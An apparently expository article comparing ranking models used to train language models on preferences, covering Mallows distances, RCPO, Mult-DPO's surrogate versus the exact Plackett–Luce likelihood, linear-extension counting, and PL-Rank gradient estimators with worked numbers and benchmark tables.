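Squaring the distance each item moves gives Spearman's distance, for which much less is known. *Sequential Rank and Preference Learning with the Bayesian Mallows Model* (2024) cites published counts for up to 20 items, compared with 50 for the footrule, and relies on approximations or sampling beyond that. Alimohammadi and Asgari prove that an efficient approximation exists when the model raises the distance each item moves to any power of at least 1. Because large moves are exponentially unlikely,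 Alimohammadi and Asgari set the matrix entries far from the diagonal to zero, which leaves a matrix simple enough to sum over. When they fitted the power to American college sports, they got 1.09 for basketball and 0.44 for football, where long-range upsets are relatively more common. Their guarantee doesn't cover the football value because it is below 1.

Computing the normalizing constant is not much of an obstacle for lists as short as those labellers rank. The constant depends on n and θ but not on the central ranking, since relabelling the items turns any central ranking into any other. A computer can go through the 362,880 rankings of nine responses once, count how many are at each distance from the central ranking, and reuse the counts for every prompt.

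### Finding the central ranking

Every central ranking has the same constant, so the one that best explains a set of observed rankings has the smallest total distance from them. For the Kendall distance, this is the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements. Finding it is NP-hard, and *Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes that this holds with as few as four input rankings.

The difficulty comes from circular majorities, like those of the three judges who rank A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Any central ranking must overrule the majority on at least one pair. With three items, it's easy to see that the judges' own rankings are the best choices, each with four total disagreements. With many items, the number of ways to break the circles grows very quickly. Meilă notes that the problem can become tractable when judges largely agree.

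For the footrule, finding the central ranking is easy. Each response adds to the total distance the number of places between its position and where each judge put it, summed over the judges. This amount doesn't depend on where the other responses go, so the task is to match responses to positions with the smallest total distance, and fast algorithms for this have existed for decades. With the Kendall distance, the central ranking is hard to find, but the constant is easier to compute than the footrule's.

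Language model developers usually have only one ranking per prompt, and the central ranking that best fits it is that same ranking. They need a neural network that produces a central ranking for each new prompt. But *Choosing to Rank* points out that ordinary gradient methods can't fit a distance-based model because its central ranking is discrete.

### Choosing from part of the list

A Mallows model is also difficult to use when judges see only some of the items. The probability that a judge picks A from a smaller set is the total probability of the full rankings that put A above the rest of that set. *Assortment Optimization Under the Mallows model*, which studies what a shop should stock, observes that this sum has an exponential number of terms and gives an expression that can be computed efficiently. *Generalized Top-k Mallows Model for Ranked Choices* (2025) still calls the restriction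 to full rankings a key challenge in applying the model more widely.

Besides speed, another issue is that the probability of one response beating another depends on how many others lie between them in the central ranking. With the Kendall distance and θ = 0.5, A beats C with probability 0.667 if they are the only two items, but 0.762 if B is ranked between them, even if a judge comparing A with C never sees B. Under the Plackett–Luce model, B would make no difference. A prompt has a practically unlimited number of possible responses, and nobody can say how many of them lie between the two that a labeller compares.

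### The reverse major index

Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, removed both the long sum and the dependence on unseen items by changing the distance. Their setting was a platform that shows different products to different customers and records their top k choices. (They are the same two researchers who later developed RCPO.)

RCPO's distance, the reverse major index, depends only on the order of neighbouring responses in a ranking. Each pair of neighbours in the opposite order to the central ranking adds n − i to the distance, where n is the number of responses and i is the position of the upper response in the pair. With three responses, a reversal between first and second place adds 2, and one between second and third place adds 1. The table compares this distance with the Kendall distance for θ = 0.5.

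| Ranking | Kendall distance | Probability | Reverse major index | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 0.381 | 0 | 0.381 |
| ACB | 1 | 0.190 | 1 | 0.190 |
| BAC | 1 | 0.190 | 2 | 0.095 |
| BCA | 2 | 0.095 | 1 | 0.190 |
| CAB | 2 | 0.095 | 2 | 0.095 |
| CBA | 3 | 0.048 | 3 | 0.048 |

Under both distances, one ranking is at distance 0, two are at 1, two are at 2 and one is at 3, so both have the constant 2.625. Feng and Tang's results imply that the constants match for every n.

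The advantage appears when someone chooses from a set. If the set has m responses, the probability of choosing the one that the central ranking puts i-th among them is:

P(i-th best) = θ^(i−1) / (1 + θ + … + θ^(m−1))

With all three responses available, A, B and C have probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. With only two available, the better one wins with probability 2/3, regardless of which other responses exist. The formula has m terms, and there is a similar one for top-k lists.

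Generating a ranking from the top shows why B drops out. The first choice has the probabilities just given. After each choice, the model continues down the central ranking from the response just chosen, and returns to the top when it reaches the bottom. Each remaining response is θ times as likely as the one before it in this circular order. A beats C if A comes first, or if B comes first and A second. A comes first with probability 4/7. B comes first with probability 2/7, and the next response in the circle is then C, so A comes second only a third of the time. The total probability that A beats C is 4/7 + 2/7 × 1/3 = 2/3. With the Kendall distance, A would follow B two thirds of the time, and the total would be 0.762.

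The circular order makes BCA twice as likely as BAC, even though BCA puts the best response last and BAC only swaps the top two. It also makes the distance asymmetric, since BCA is at distance 1 from a central ranking of ABC, but ABC is at distance 2 from a central ranking of BCA. Feng and Tang acknowledge the asymmetry and argue that no distance satisfies every reasonable requirement. They prefer theirs because its formulas are simple and it gives more weight to the top positions.

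A more serious limitation for language models is that all pairs of responses to a prompt have the same odds, so the model can't represent a list in which A and B are almost equally good and C is terrible. It also fails on "dog", "cat" and "feline" in the same way as Plackett–Luce, because an even split between "dog" and "cat" requires θ = 1, which makes all rankings equally likely. Feng and Tang note that a mixture of many such models can approximate any preference distribution, but this requires fitting a central ranking for each component.

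Even for one component, finding the best central ranking is a hard search problem, but it belongs to a well-studied type with good approximation methods. Feng and Tang report finding solutions within 2% of the optimum for 100 items in under five minutes. On survey data about sushi, their model predicted people's choices better than Plackett–Luce and an existing Mallows method, especially when the data covered only a few different sets of items. This is some evidence that the model suits human preferences about food.

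### From the distance to a training loss

RCPO treats the prompt as the context of a choice, its n responses as the options and the judge's answer as a choice of the top k. It can use any suitable choice model, replacing that model's scores with those implied by the policy. With Plackett–Luce, the loss comes from the first k fractions of the Plackett–Luce product. Tang and Feng also derive a loss from the reverse major index, and this version did best in their experiments.

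In this version, sorting the responses by the policy's scores gives the central ranking, so nobody has to search for it. Suppose the judge picks only the best response. By the formula above, the negative log-probability of this choice is −log θ times the number of responses that the policy scores higher, plus the log of the constant. The constant doesn't depend on the policy, so it can be left out. For a top-k list y1, …, yk, the loss is:

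L = −log θ · [ Σ (n − i) · s(yi+1, yi) + Σ s(yj, yk) ]

The first sum runs over i from 1 to k − 1, and the second over the responses outside the top k. The function s(a, b) is 1 if the policy scores a above b, and 0 otherwise. Each listed response is therefore compared only with the next one, except the last, which is compared with every response outside the top k. The top two of five responses require four comparisons, and the one between first and second place has four times the weight of each of the others.

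Like NDCG, this loss depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs smoothing for gradient training. Tang and Feng replace s(a, b) with the logistic function σ(r(a) − r(b)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With the earlier weights of 4, 2 and 1, and a judge who ranks A first and B second, the step version of the bracket is 0 because the policy has the order right. The smoothed version is 2 × 1/3 + 1/3 = 1, and it falls as the policy moves the scores further apart.

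Smoothing restores some of the information the model had discarded, since the sizes of the score differences now matter. The loss is also no longer exactly a negative log-probability, because it still omits the sum that makes the probabilities add to 1, and after smoothing that sum depends on the scores.

Unlike DPO's loss, the smoothed loss gives little influence to a pair that the policy confidently ranks opposite to its label. If the policy gives the preferred response only a 10% chance of beating the rejected one, DPO's loss pushes their scores apart with a slope of 0.9. The smoothed loss has a slope of 0.09, multiplied by −log θ, and is steepest where the two scores are equal. Reducing the influence of such pairs helps if the label is wrong, which may be why Tang and Feng describe the method as robust to noise, but it slows learning if the label is right.

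The remaining parameter, the dispersion θ, can differ between prompts. One ranking per prompt doesn't show how much judges vary, so Tang and Feng estimate θ from the language model. They adapt a formula from an earlier method, MallowsPO, that uses the entropy of the model's next-token predictions as a fraction of its maximum. If the fraction is 5%, −log θ is 3.0, and if it is 20%, −log θ is 1.6. A prompt at 5% therefore counts almost twice as much in training as one at 20%.

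This assumes that judges agree more about prompts where the model is surer of its next word. But a request for a poem allows many possible next words, and readers might still agree about which of five poems is best. According to Tang and Feng, the developers of MallowsPO checked the estimate in a synthetic experiment. In RCPO, θ is best understood as a weight on each prompt, since it doesn't measure disagreement in the rankings themselves.

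### Results on Llama-3-8B

Tang and Feng sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of about 64,000 prompts and ranked them with a reward model. They trained the same model with each loss and had GPT-4.1-mini compare each trained model's answers with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical prompts, and the last column uses 1,961 held-out prompts from UltraFeedback. "Mallows" here means the version with the reverse major index.

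| Training loss | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| SimPO, best against worst | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| DPO-AllPairs | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| Mallows, best against worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Plackett–Luce, best of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
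| Mallows, best of five | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two of five | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
| Mallows, top two of five | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

The paper emphasises that the last method beats IPO, an older pairwise loss, by 19.5 points in raw win rate on AlpacaEval. IPO is the strongest baseline only because Tang and Feng count DPO and SimPO as special cases of their own framework. The last method leads DPO by 12.8 points in raw win rate, but by 0.7 points after the length adjustment. The 0.7-point lead could be due to chance, given the reported standard errors, and SimPO scores higher than both methods. The Mallows model's raw win rate is 11 points above its adjusted one, while DPO's two rates are almost equal, so much of the raw gain probably comes from longer answers.

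Most of the 12.8-point gain also comes from the loss rather than the longer rankings. With the same training pairs as DPO, the Mallows loss already reaches a raw win rate of 48.7%, a gain of 8.5 points. Tang and Feng say training on the top two generally works better than training on the best alone. This is true of their Mallows results, but with the Plackett–Luce loss the top two did slightly worse on every measure except Arena-Hard.

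DPO-AllPairs uses the seven pairs that a top-two list of five responses implies. It did worse than DPO on a single pair, even though DPO on all pairs had done well in experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. Training took 11.5 hours, compared with 1.5 for one pair and 3.5 for the losses that use all five responses. We would expect a roughly sevenfold increase over one pair if the trainer handled each pair as a separate example. This may have caused the same overfitting that OpenAI saw with pairs scattered across batches. If so, the worse result is due more to how the pairs were batched than to the use of pairs.

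The advantage on Arena-Hard disappears when GPT-5-mini is the judge. DPO then scores 25.9 and the Mallows loss on the top two scores 25.8. The Mallows loss on pairs scores highest, at 27.4, and SimPO scores 27.2.

Results with other starting models are also mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, the Mallows loss on the top two beat DPO in raw win rate (59.8 to 56.1) but lost after the length adjustment (55.6 to 58.0). On Mistral-7B, it won clearly on both AlpacaEval measures (29.6 to DPO's 23.3 after the adjustment), but on Arena-Hard it only matched DPO and was behind SimPO.

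A single fixed reward model, rather than people, ranked the training responses, so there was no disagreement for a preference distribution to model. The experiments therefore test the Mallows loss as a way to train on a reward model's rankings, but they can't show whether human rankings of responses cluster around a centre in the way the reverse major index assumes.

### List size and the number of positions

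Tang and Feng also varied the number of responses n and the number of ranked positions k, using the Mallows loss on Llama-3-8B:

| n | k | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 40.3 | 50.5 | 36.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 39.6 | 49.7 | 36.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 3.5 |
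| 5 | 3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 37.7 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 | 3.5 |

Training time grows roughly in proportion to n, because the policy has to process every response, but it hardly depends on k. The last row is equivalent to using complete rankings. There are 120 possible complete rankings, six times the number of top-two lists, but the loss still requires only four comparisons.

With five responses, k = 2 did best on AlpacaEval and k = 3 on Arena-Hard. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge, so including it adds noise and makes more work for annotators. Added noise is plausible even with a reward model, but the differences are too small to establish it. The raw win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 points, so 53.0 for the top two and 51.1 for the full ranking could easily come from equally good models. On the length-controlled win rates,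 k = 2 beats a full ranking by two points with much smaller standard errors, but those errors don't include the variation between training runs.

Longer lists might still be worthwhile when prompts are scarce. Tang and Feng report that the Mallows loss on the top two of five responses matched DPO's AlpacaEval results with about 40% of the training data. Training with this loss takes 3.5 hours on the full data set, so 40% would take about 1.4 hours, almost the same as DPO on all of it. The method would therefore save prompts rather than training time, and it requires sampling and scoring five responses for each prompt.

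## Mult-DPO: responses left unordered

The top-k lists used in RCPO rank the best responses, but people often give unordered feedback, as when a viewer gives several films five stars or a tester marks some answers as acceptable. This feedback contains less information than a full ranking, but training on it can take far more computation. *Mult-DPO* reduces that computation by using an approximation, for recommender systems built on language models.

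An incomplete report's probability is a sum over the full rankings that agree with it, as in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), but under the Plackett–Luce model this sum often collapses to a single product. For ten responses:

| What the judge reports | Full rankings that agree | Products left to add |
|---|---|---|
| All ten in order | 1 | 1 |
| The top three in order | 5,040 | 1 |
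| Only the best | 362,880 | 1 |
| One response beats another | 1,814,400 | 1 |
| Five good and five bad | 14,400 | 120 |
| Only the worst | 362,880 | 362,880 |

The orders of responses below the judge's list drop out of the sum, as they do with ListNet's groups. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) relies on this for top-k lists, and *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) gives equally short formulas for a ranked subset and a single best response. But when the top responses are unordered, each possible order gives different denominators for the later choices. If the judge names only the worst of ten responses, the nine above it are unordered, so the probability takes much more computation than if the judge names only the best.

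### Adding up the orders

Let k be the number of preferred responses and R the total weight of the rejected ones. Take the weights 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C again, and suppose a judge prefers A and B to C without ordering A and B. The rankings ABC and BAC agree with this:

P = 4/7 × 2/3 + 2/7 × 4/5 = 0.381 + 0.229 = 0.610

With k preferred responses, there are k! products to add. The rejected responses affect them only through R, however many there are.

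The appendix of *Mult-DPO* also derives a sum with 2^k terms. In the example, it starts from 1 and subtracts the ways the judge's report could be wrong. C has a 1/5 chance of beating A and a 1/3 chance of beating B. Subtracting both removes the rankings in which C beats both of them twice, so we add back their probability, which is 1/7:

P = 1 − 1/5 − 1/3 + 1/7 = 0.610

In general, each subset S of the preferred group contributes a term R / (R + weight of S), the probability that some rejected response ranks above all of S. The term is added if S has an even number of members and subtracted if it has an odd number. The sum has 32 terms instead of 120 for five preferred responses, and 1,024 instead of 3.6 million for ten. *Mult-DPO* still describes it as intractable for moderate k.

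### The multinomial surrogate

The approximation treats the report as k independent draws from the whole list, with each response's chance equal to its share of the total weight T. It then computes the probability that the draws contain every preferred response exactly once:

surrogate = k! × (product of the preferred weights) / T^k

The probability of drawing A and B once each is 2 × 4/7 × 2/7 = 16/49, or about 0.327. Given the total weight, the calculation takes only about k steps. The formula is a surrogate because it describes draws that can repeat a response, rather than rankings. For example, drawing A twice is just as likely as drawing A and B once each.

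The surrogate is never larger than the exact probability because it divides by T at every choice, while the Plackett–Luce denominators shrink as chosen responses are removed. The surrogate loss is therefore an upper bound on the exact loss. The surrogate's first denominator is correct, and each of the other k − 1 is too large by at most a factor of T/R, so the exact probability is at most (T/R)^(k−1) times the surrogate. In the example, this limit is 7 and the actual ratio is 1.87. With only one preferred response, the surrogate is exact and its loss is the one Hong and colleagues used for instruction following.

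*Mult-DPO* points out that the bound tightens when the rejected responses carry more weight, so it recommends training on ones that are plausible under the policy. But successful training shifts weight towards the preferred responses, which loosens the bound again.

The exact loss and the surrogate can also train a model differently even when their probabilities are close. At the weights 4, 2 and 1, a gradient step on the exact loss raises A's score by 0.13 and B's by 0.30, and lowers C's by 0.43. A step on the surrogate raises B's score by 0.43 and lowers C's by 0.29, but it also lowers A's by 0.14, even though the judge preferred A. Apart from a constant and a factor of k, the number of preferred responses, the surrogate is ListNet's first-position loss with the target divided equally among the preferred responses. It therefore lowers the score of any preferred response with more than 1/k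 of the total weight. Here k is 2, and A has more than half the weight.

The exact loss approaches zero whenever all the preferred responses are far above the rejected ones, however much the preferred responses differ from each other. With k preferred responses, the surrogate probability can't exceed k!/k^k, which is 0.5 for k = 2 and about 0.04 for k = 5, and it reaches this limit only if the preferred responses have equal weights. *Mult-DPO* acknowledges this uniform target and recommends the method for interchangeable preferred items.

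The equal target also distorts the preference distribution. Suppose many judges rank responses A, B and C according to a Plackett–Luce model with weights 4, 2 and 1, and each reports their top two without ordering them. A appears in 90% of the reports, B in 71% and C in 39%. The surrogate fits these frequencies with weights of about 2.3, 1.8 and 1, however many judges there are, while the exact likelihood would recover 4, 2 and 1.

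### Results on recommendations

*Mult-DPO* tests the surrogate on Goodreads (books), MovieLens-10M (films) and Reddit-V2 (conversations in which people ask for recommendations). For MovieLens, the preferred items are films the user rated 5, and the rejected ones are a random sample of films the user hadn't rated. For Reddit, the preferred items combine the suggestions that different users made in the same conversation.

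The table gives NDCG for the top five recommendations, multiplied by 100, when the trained model ranks the whole catalogue. BIGRec is ordinary fine-tuning on recommendations, without preference training. S-DPO compares one preferred item with several rejected ones, and LiPO (BT) adds up the DPO losses of all preferred–rejected pairs.

| Method | Goodreads, 0.5B | MovieLens, 0.5B | Reddit, 0.5B | Goodreads, 3B | MovieLens, 3B | Reddit, 3B |
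|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIGRec | 7.8 | 6.6 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 7.5 | 12.3 |
| DPO, one pair | 3.9 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| S-DPO | 7.6 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 11.8 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| LiPO (BT) | 8.6 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Mult-DPO | 9.5 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 12.9 | 7.5 | 13.7 |

Mult-DPO did better than every other DPO method in all six columns. The reported standard errors are between 0.20 and 0.35, so its lead over LiPO (BT) is clear on Reddit but could be chance for the smaller model on MovieLens and the larger one on Goodreads. With the larger model, the lead widens on Reddit and MovieLens but shrinks from 0.9 to 0.4 on Goodreads, so the paper's claim that it widens with model size is only partly right. BIGRec, which has no preference training, roughly matches Mult-DPO on MovieLens by this measure, but Mult-DPO is ahead when the measure covers the top 15 or 20.

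On MovieLens, an extended version separated the preferred items further, using four preference levels based on the ratings, and raised the small model's score from 6.5 to 7.3. Resampling the rejected items each epoch, with a strong bias towards those the policy favoured, also improved results on Goodreads. This agrees with the advice to tighten the bound, but harder comparisons could help for other reasons, since a policy learns little from rejecting items it already ranks near the bottom.

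None of this shows how the surrogate compares with the exact loss it replaces. The exact loss was computed only for examples with at most three preferred items. On these examples, the surrogate loss stayed above the exact loss during training, as the theorem implies. But using only these examples removed most of the training data, and according to the paper, the resulting test scores are uninformative.

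### The exact likelihood as an integral

The restriction to three preferred items wasn't necessary. We can treat each response as arriving after a random waiting time, drawn from an exponential distribution whose rate is the response's weight. A, with weight 4, takes a quarter of a unit of time on average, and C takes one unit. Ranking the responses by arrival gives exactly the Plackett–Luce model, because each remaining response's chance of arriving next is always proportional to its weight, no matter how long we have waited.

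The judge's report is true if every preferred response arrives before the first rejected one. If the first rejected response arrives at time t, a preferred response with weight w has already arrived with probability 1 − e^(−wt). The arrivals are independent, so we can multiply these probabilities for the whole preferred group. Then we average over t. Replacing t with u = e^(−Rt), which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, gives:

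P = ∫ (1 − u^(w1/R)) · (1 − u^(w2/R)) · … · (1 − u^(wk/R)) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

For A and B, the integrand is (1 − u⁴)(1 − u²). Averaging its values at the midpoints of ten equal intervals gives 0.60954, compared with an exact value of 0.60952. Each additional preferred response adds one factor at each point, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to k for a fixed number of points.

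The same integral appears in the appendix of *Mult-DPO* as a step towards the formula with 2^k terms. Multiplying out the brackets creates those terms, which alternate in sign and nearly cancel. With ten preferred and ten rejected responses of equal weight, the probability is about 0.000005, but the absolute values of the 1,024 terms add up to almost 700. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, rounding errors could be larger than the probability itself. Computing the integral directly avoids this cancellation because the integrand is never negative.

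Ma, Yi and colleagues had already used this integral to train ranking models in *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (2020). They credit Kool, van Hoof and Welling's *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) with the case in which the two groups make up the whole list, and extend it to any number of ordered groups, with one integral for each group except the last. The probabilities of the groups multiply, so the method never has to consider combinations of their internal orders.

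Let S be the size of the largest group above the bottom one. Summing over the possible orders takes about n + S! steps. Ma and colleagues prove that, if the scores stay within a moderate range, n + S³/ε steps are enough, up to constant factors, to keep the numerical error below ε in both the likelihood and its gradients. For the likelihood alone, the number of intervals grows in proportion to S/ε. The guarantee covers the error in the probability, but the loss uses its logarithm, so very small probabilities need a smaller ε.

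The main experiments used 10,000 intervals, so evaluating the integral for ten preferred responses involves 100,000 factors. A language model with half a billion parameters does about a billion operations per token, so the integral would add little to the computation needed for training.

### Evidence against the surrogate

Ma and colleagues also compared the integral with a lower bound that has the same formula as Mult-DPO's surrogate, including the version for several preference levels. They attribute this bound to *A grouped ranking model for item preference parameter* (Hino, Fujimoto and Murata, 2010), which proposed a model for data such as film and restaurant ratings. *Mult-DPO* cites neither paper.

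In simulations with rankings drawn from a known Plackett–Luce model, the integral recovered the true weights best in every setting. With few items, the lower bound did worse than training on pairs, which we would expect because the bound turns weights of 4, 2 and 1 into 2.3, 1.8 and 1.

Ma and colleagues then trained small neural networks to tag documents, treating each document's correct labels as the preferred group and all others as the rejected group. The table shows the percentage of the top five predicted labels that were correct. "Pairs" means RankNet, which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each pair.

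| Data set | Correct labels per document | Integral | Lower bound | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious-1K | 19.0 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 53.6 |
| Eurlex-4K | 5.3 | 51.8 | 41.4 | 52.6 |
| Wiki10-31K | 18.6 | 63.0 | 44.9 | 57.0 |
| Delicious-200K | 75.5 | 39.2 | 35.7 | 36.9 |

The integral beat the lower bound on all four data sets. It also beat pairs on the three data sets with many correct labels per document, but not on Eurlex-4K. Ma and colleagues explain that documents in Eurlex-4K have only a few correct labels, so splitting them into pairs loses little information. In simulated data with 100,000 items, the integral took almost as little computation as the lower bound.

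These 2020 results come from two-layer networks and may not carry over to language models. They also conflict with the recommendation experiments on whether the surrogate beats pairs. But they show that the exact likelihood is practical with dozens of preferred items, so the comparison missing from *Mult-DPO* is feasible.

### Arbitrary partial orders

The integral requires every preferred response to beat every rejected one. Judges, or automatic verifiers that check responses on different criteria, may order only some of these pairs. Suppose A beats C, B beats C and B beats D, but nobody has compared A with D. This is a partial order, a set of comparisons that contains no circles but may leave some pairs undecided. Five of the 24 full rankings agree with it: ABCD, ABDC, BACD, BADC and BDAC.

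If all four responses have equal weights, every ranking has probability 1/24, so the partial order, which is compatible with five rankings, has probability 5/24, or about 0.208. For n responses with equal weights, a partial order's probability is the number of compatible rankings divided by n!. A method that could compute the exact Plackett–Luce probability of any partial order could therefore count its compatible rankings, called linear extensions.

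Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that this counting problem is #P-complete. The class #P contains counting problems in which a computer can check each proposed solution in polynomial time. Here a solution is a ranking, and checking it means confirming that it obeys every comparison. A problem in #P is complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Such an algorithm would also imply P = NP, because counting the solutions shows whether there are any.

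Dittmer and Pak (2020), in *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets*, proved that counting compatible rankings stays #P-complete when no three responses form a chain, as in the example with A, B, C and D. A long list of separate comparisons can therefore be hard to handle even if no response is both above one response and below another. Compatible rankings are still easy to count when the feedback comes in ordered groups, because their number is the product of the factorials of the group sizes.

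The result concerns how the computation grows with the number of responses, and short lists are still manageable. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026), which infers which of an AI agent's recorded steps had to come before others, describes a standard method that takes at most about n · 2^n operations for n items. The method goes through the sets of items that could fill the first places and stores one count for each set. We can adapt it to unequal weights by storing probabilities instead, because under the Plackett–Luce model the next choice depends on which responses remain, not on the order of those already chosen. For nine responses there are at most 512 sets, compared with 362,880 rankings.

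Oka (2026), in *Counting Linear Extensions Faster than $2^n$*, reduces the growth to about 1.791^n. For 20 items, this lowers the dominant factor from about a million to 115,000. But the method saves work by grouping items that face the same remaining constraints, and those items are no longer interchangeable when their weights differ. For longer lists, *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* recommends approximation and sampling, or a model that avoids exact counting.

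*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) trains a language model on the joint likelihood of a partial order. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) instead gives each response a separate choice problem, in which it must win against all the responses it is known to beat. In the example with equal weights, B beats both C and D with probability 1/3, and A beats C with probability 1/2. The product is 0.167, which is closer to the partial order's exact probability of 0.208 than the 0.125 we get by multiplying the three pair probabilities.

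*What is in #P and what is not?* (2022) describes an inequality, proved by Björner and Wachs, which implies that this product is never larger than the exact probability when the weights are equal. The two are equal when the partial order branches like a tree, with at most one response immediately above each response. Under the Plackett–Luce model, they are equal for such trees even when the weights differ, so the exact probability of this kind of feedback needs only one product, as it does for a full ranking. The example isn't a tree because both A and B are immediately above C.

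## PL-Rank: averaging over sampled rankings

The losses described so far measure how well a model fits judges' rankings. A search engine developer may care more about the quality of the rankings the model produces. If the model draws them from a Plackett–Luce distribution, their average quality and its gradient are both sums over n! rankings. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (Oosterhuis, 2021) introduced PL-Rank, which estimates the gradient from a sample of rankings.

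### The average to be estimated

Suppose A, B and C again have weights 4, 2 and 1, and only C is relevant, with a gain of 1. A ranking's quality, measured by DCG, is the discount for C's position, which is 1 for first, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. C comes first with probability 0.143, second with 0.248 and third with 0.610, so the expected quality is 0.60. Raising C's score increases the expected quality, with a slope of 0.079.

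Short lists don't need sampling. For nine responses, the method that goes through sets of already-placed items gives the exact expected quality in about 2,300 steps. But one of Oosterhuis's data sets averages 125 documents per query, and even for just the top five positions, the method would have to go through about ten million sets for each query at each training step.

### Drawing a ranking with Gumbel noise

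We could draw a ranking by choosing the first response, recalculating the probabilities, choosing the second, and so on. *PLR* (2026), which searches for good orders of the examples in a language model's prompt, calls this procedure inherently sequential and uses a shortcut. For each response, draw a number u evenly between 0 and 1, and add Gumbel noise to the score:

noisy score = r − log(−log u)

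Sorting the responses by noisy score produces a Plackett–Luce ranking. If the random numbers for A, B and C are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5, the noise is −0.19, 2.25 and 0.37. The noisy scores are 1.20, 2.94 and 0.37, so the ranking is BAC.

This works for the same reason as the random waiting times in the last section. A response with weight w arrives at time −log(u)/w, and the negative logarithm of that time is its noisy score, so the earliest arrival has the highest noisy score. As *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) explains, the same noisy scores determine every position, so a top-k list needs only the k largest. *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (2019) traces the connection to a 1977 paper by Yellott.

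### From sampled rankings to a gradient

The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. This turns the sum over n! rankings into an average that we can estimate from N draws:

slope ≈ average of (quality of the ranking) × (slope of its log-probability)

This is the score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE or the basic policy gradient. It is correct on average but can be far off for any one ranking. Suppose the model draws ABC, which has a quality of 0.5. C had a 1/7 chance of being picked first and a 1/3 chance of being picked second, and it was passed over both times, so the slope of the log-probability with respect to C's score is −1/7 − 1/3 = −0.476. The estimate is 0.5 × −0.476 = −0.238. Following it would lower C's score, even though C is the only relevant response, because the formula makes any sampled ranking with positive quality more likely,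 and this ranking puts C last.

Oosterhuis improves this estimator in two steps. The first step credits each choice only with the quality earned from that position down. When a relevant document is in first place, the basic estimator also increases the probability of every later choice in that ranking, although those choices contributed nothing to the document's reward. These effects cancel out over many samples but add noise when there are few.

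The second step uses the Plackett–Luce probabilities themselves. At each position where a response was still available, the model's probability of choosing it there is known, so we don't have to wait for a sample in which this happens. The version called PL-Rank-2 estimates a response's slope from one ranking as:

(quality earned below the response) + Σ (chance of choosing it here) × (quality it would earn here − quality earned from here down)

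The sum runs from the first position down to the response's own. For C in the ranking ABC, the first term is zero and the sum is 1/7 × (1 − 0.5) + 1/3 × (0.63 − 0.5) = 0.115. This estimate has the right sign even though C came last. A relevant document can therefore gain from samples in which it is not in the top k.

We can work out the spread of the estimates for C's slope by going through all six rankings:

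| Estimator | Standard deviation, one ranking | Rankings needed for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.40 | 2,500 |
| Basic, with average quality subtracted | 0.11 | 180 |
| PL-Rank-2 | 0.04 | 26 |

The middle row subtracts the expected quality of 0.60 from each ranking's quality before multiplying. Subtracting this "baseline" doesn't change the average estimate, because the slopes of the log-probabilities average to zero. In practice, the baseline has to be estimated too, usually from the other samples. *Follow the Winners* (De Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) describes the same technique in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models that computes a baseline from repeated attempts at the same prompt.

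### Cost and measured speed

Oosterhuis trained small neural networks on three public search data sets to maximise DCG over the top five positions. The basic estimator needed 1,000 sampled rankings per query to get close to the best results, while crediting each choice separately needed about 100. PL-Rank-2 improved on separate crediting mostly when there were fewer than 100 samples. The table shows each method's average DCG after the same training time on the same type of processor. The number of samples grew during training.

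| Estimator | Yahoo, 100 minutes | MSLR, 120 minutes | Istella, 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 11.03 | 8.21 | 18.75 |
| Separate credit for each choice | 11.31 | 8.33 | 19.23 |
| PL-Rank-1 | 11.38 | 8.39 | 19.31 |
| PL-Rank-2 | 11.42 | 8.39 | 19.38 |

PL-Rank-1 computes the same estimate as the method in the second row, but faster. Between two thirds and three quarters of the total gain comes from crediting choices separately, which doesn't depend on the Plackett–Luce formula.

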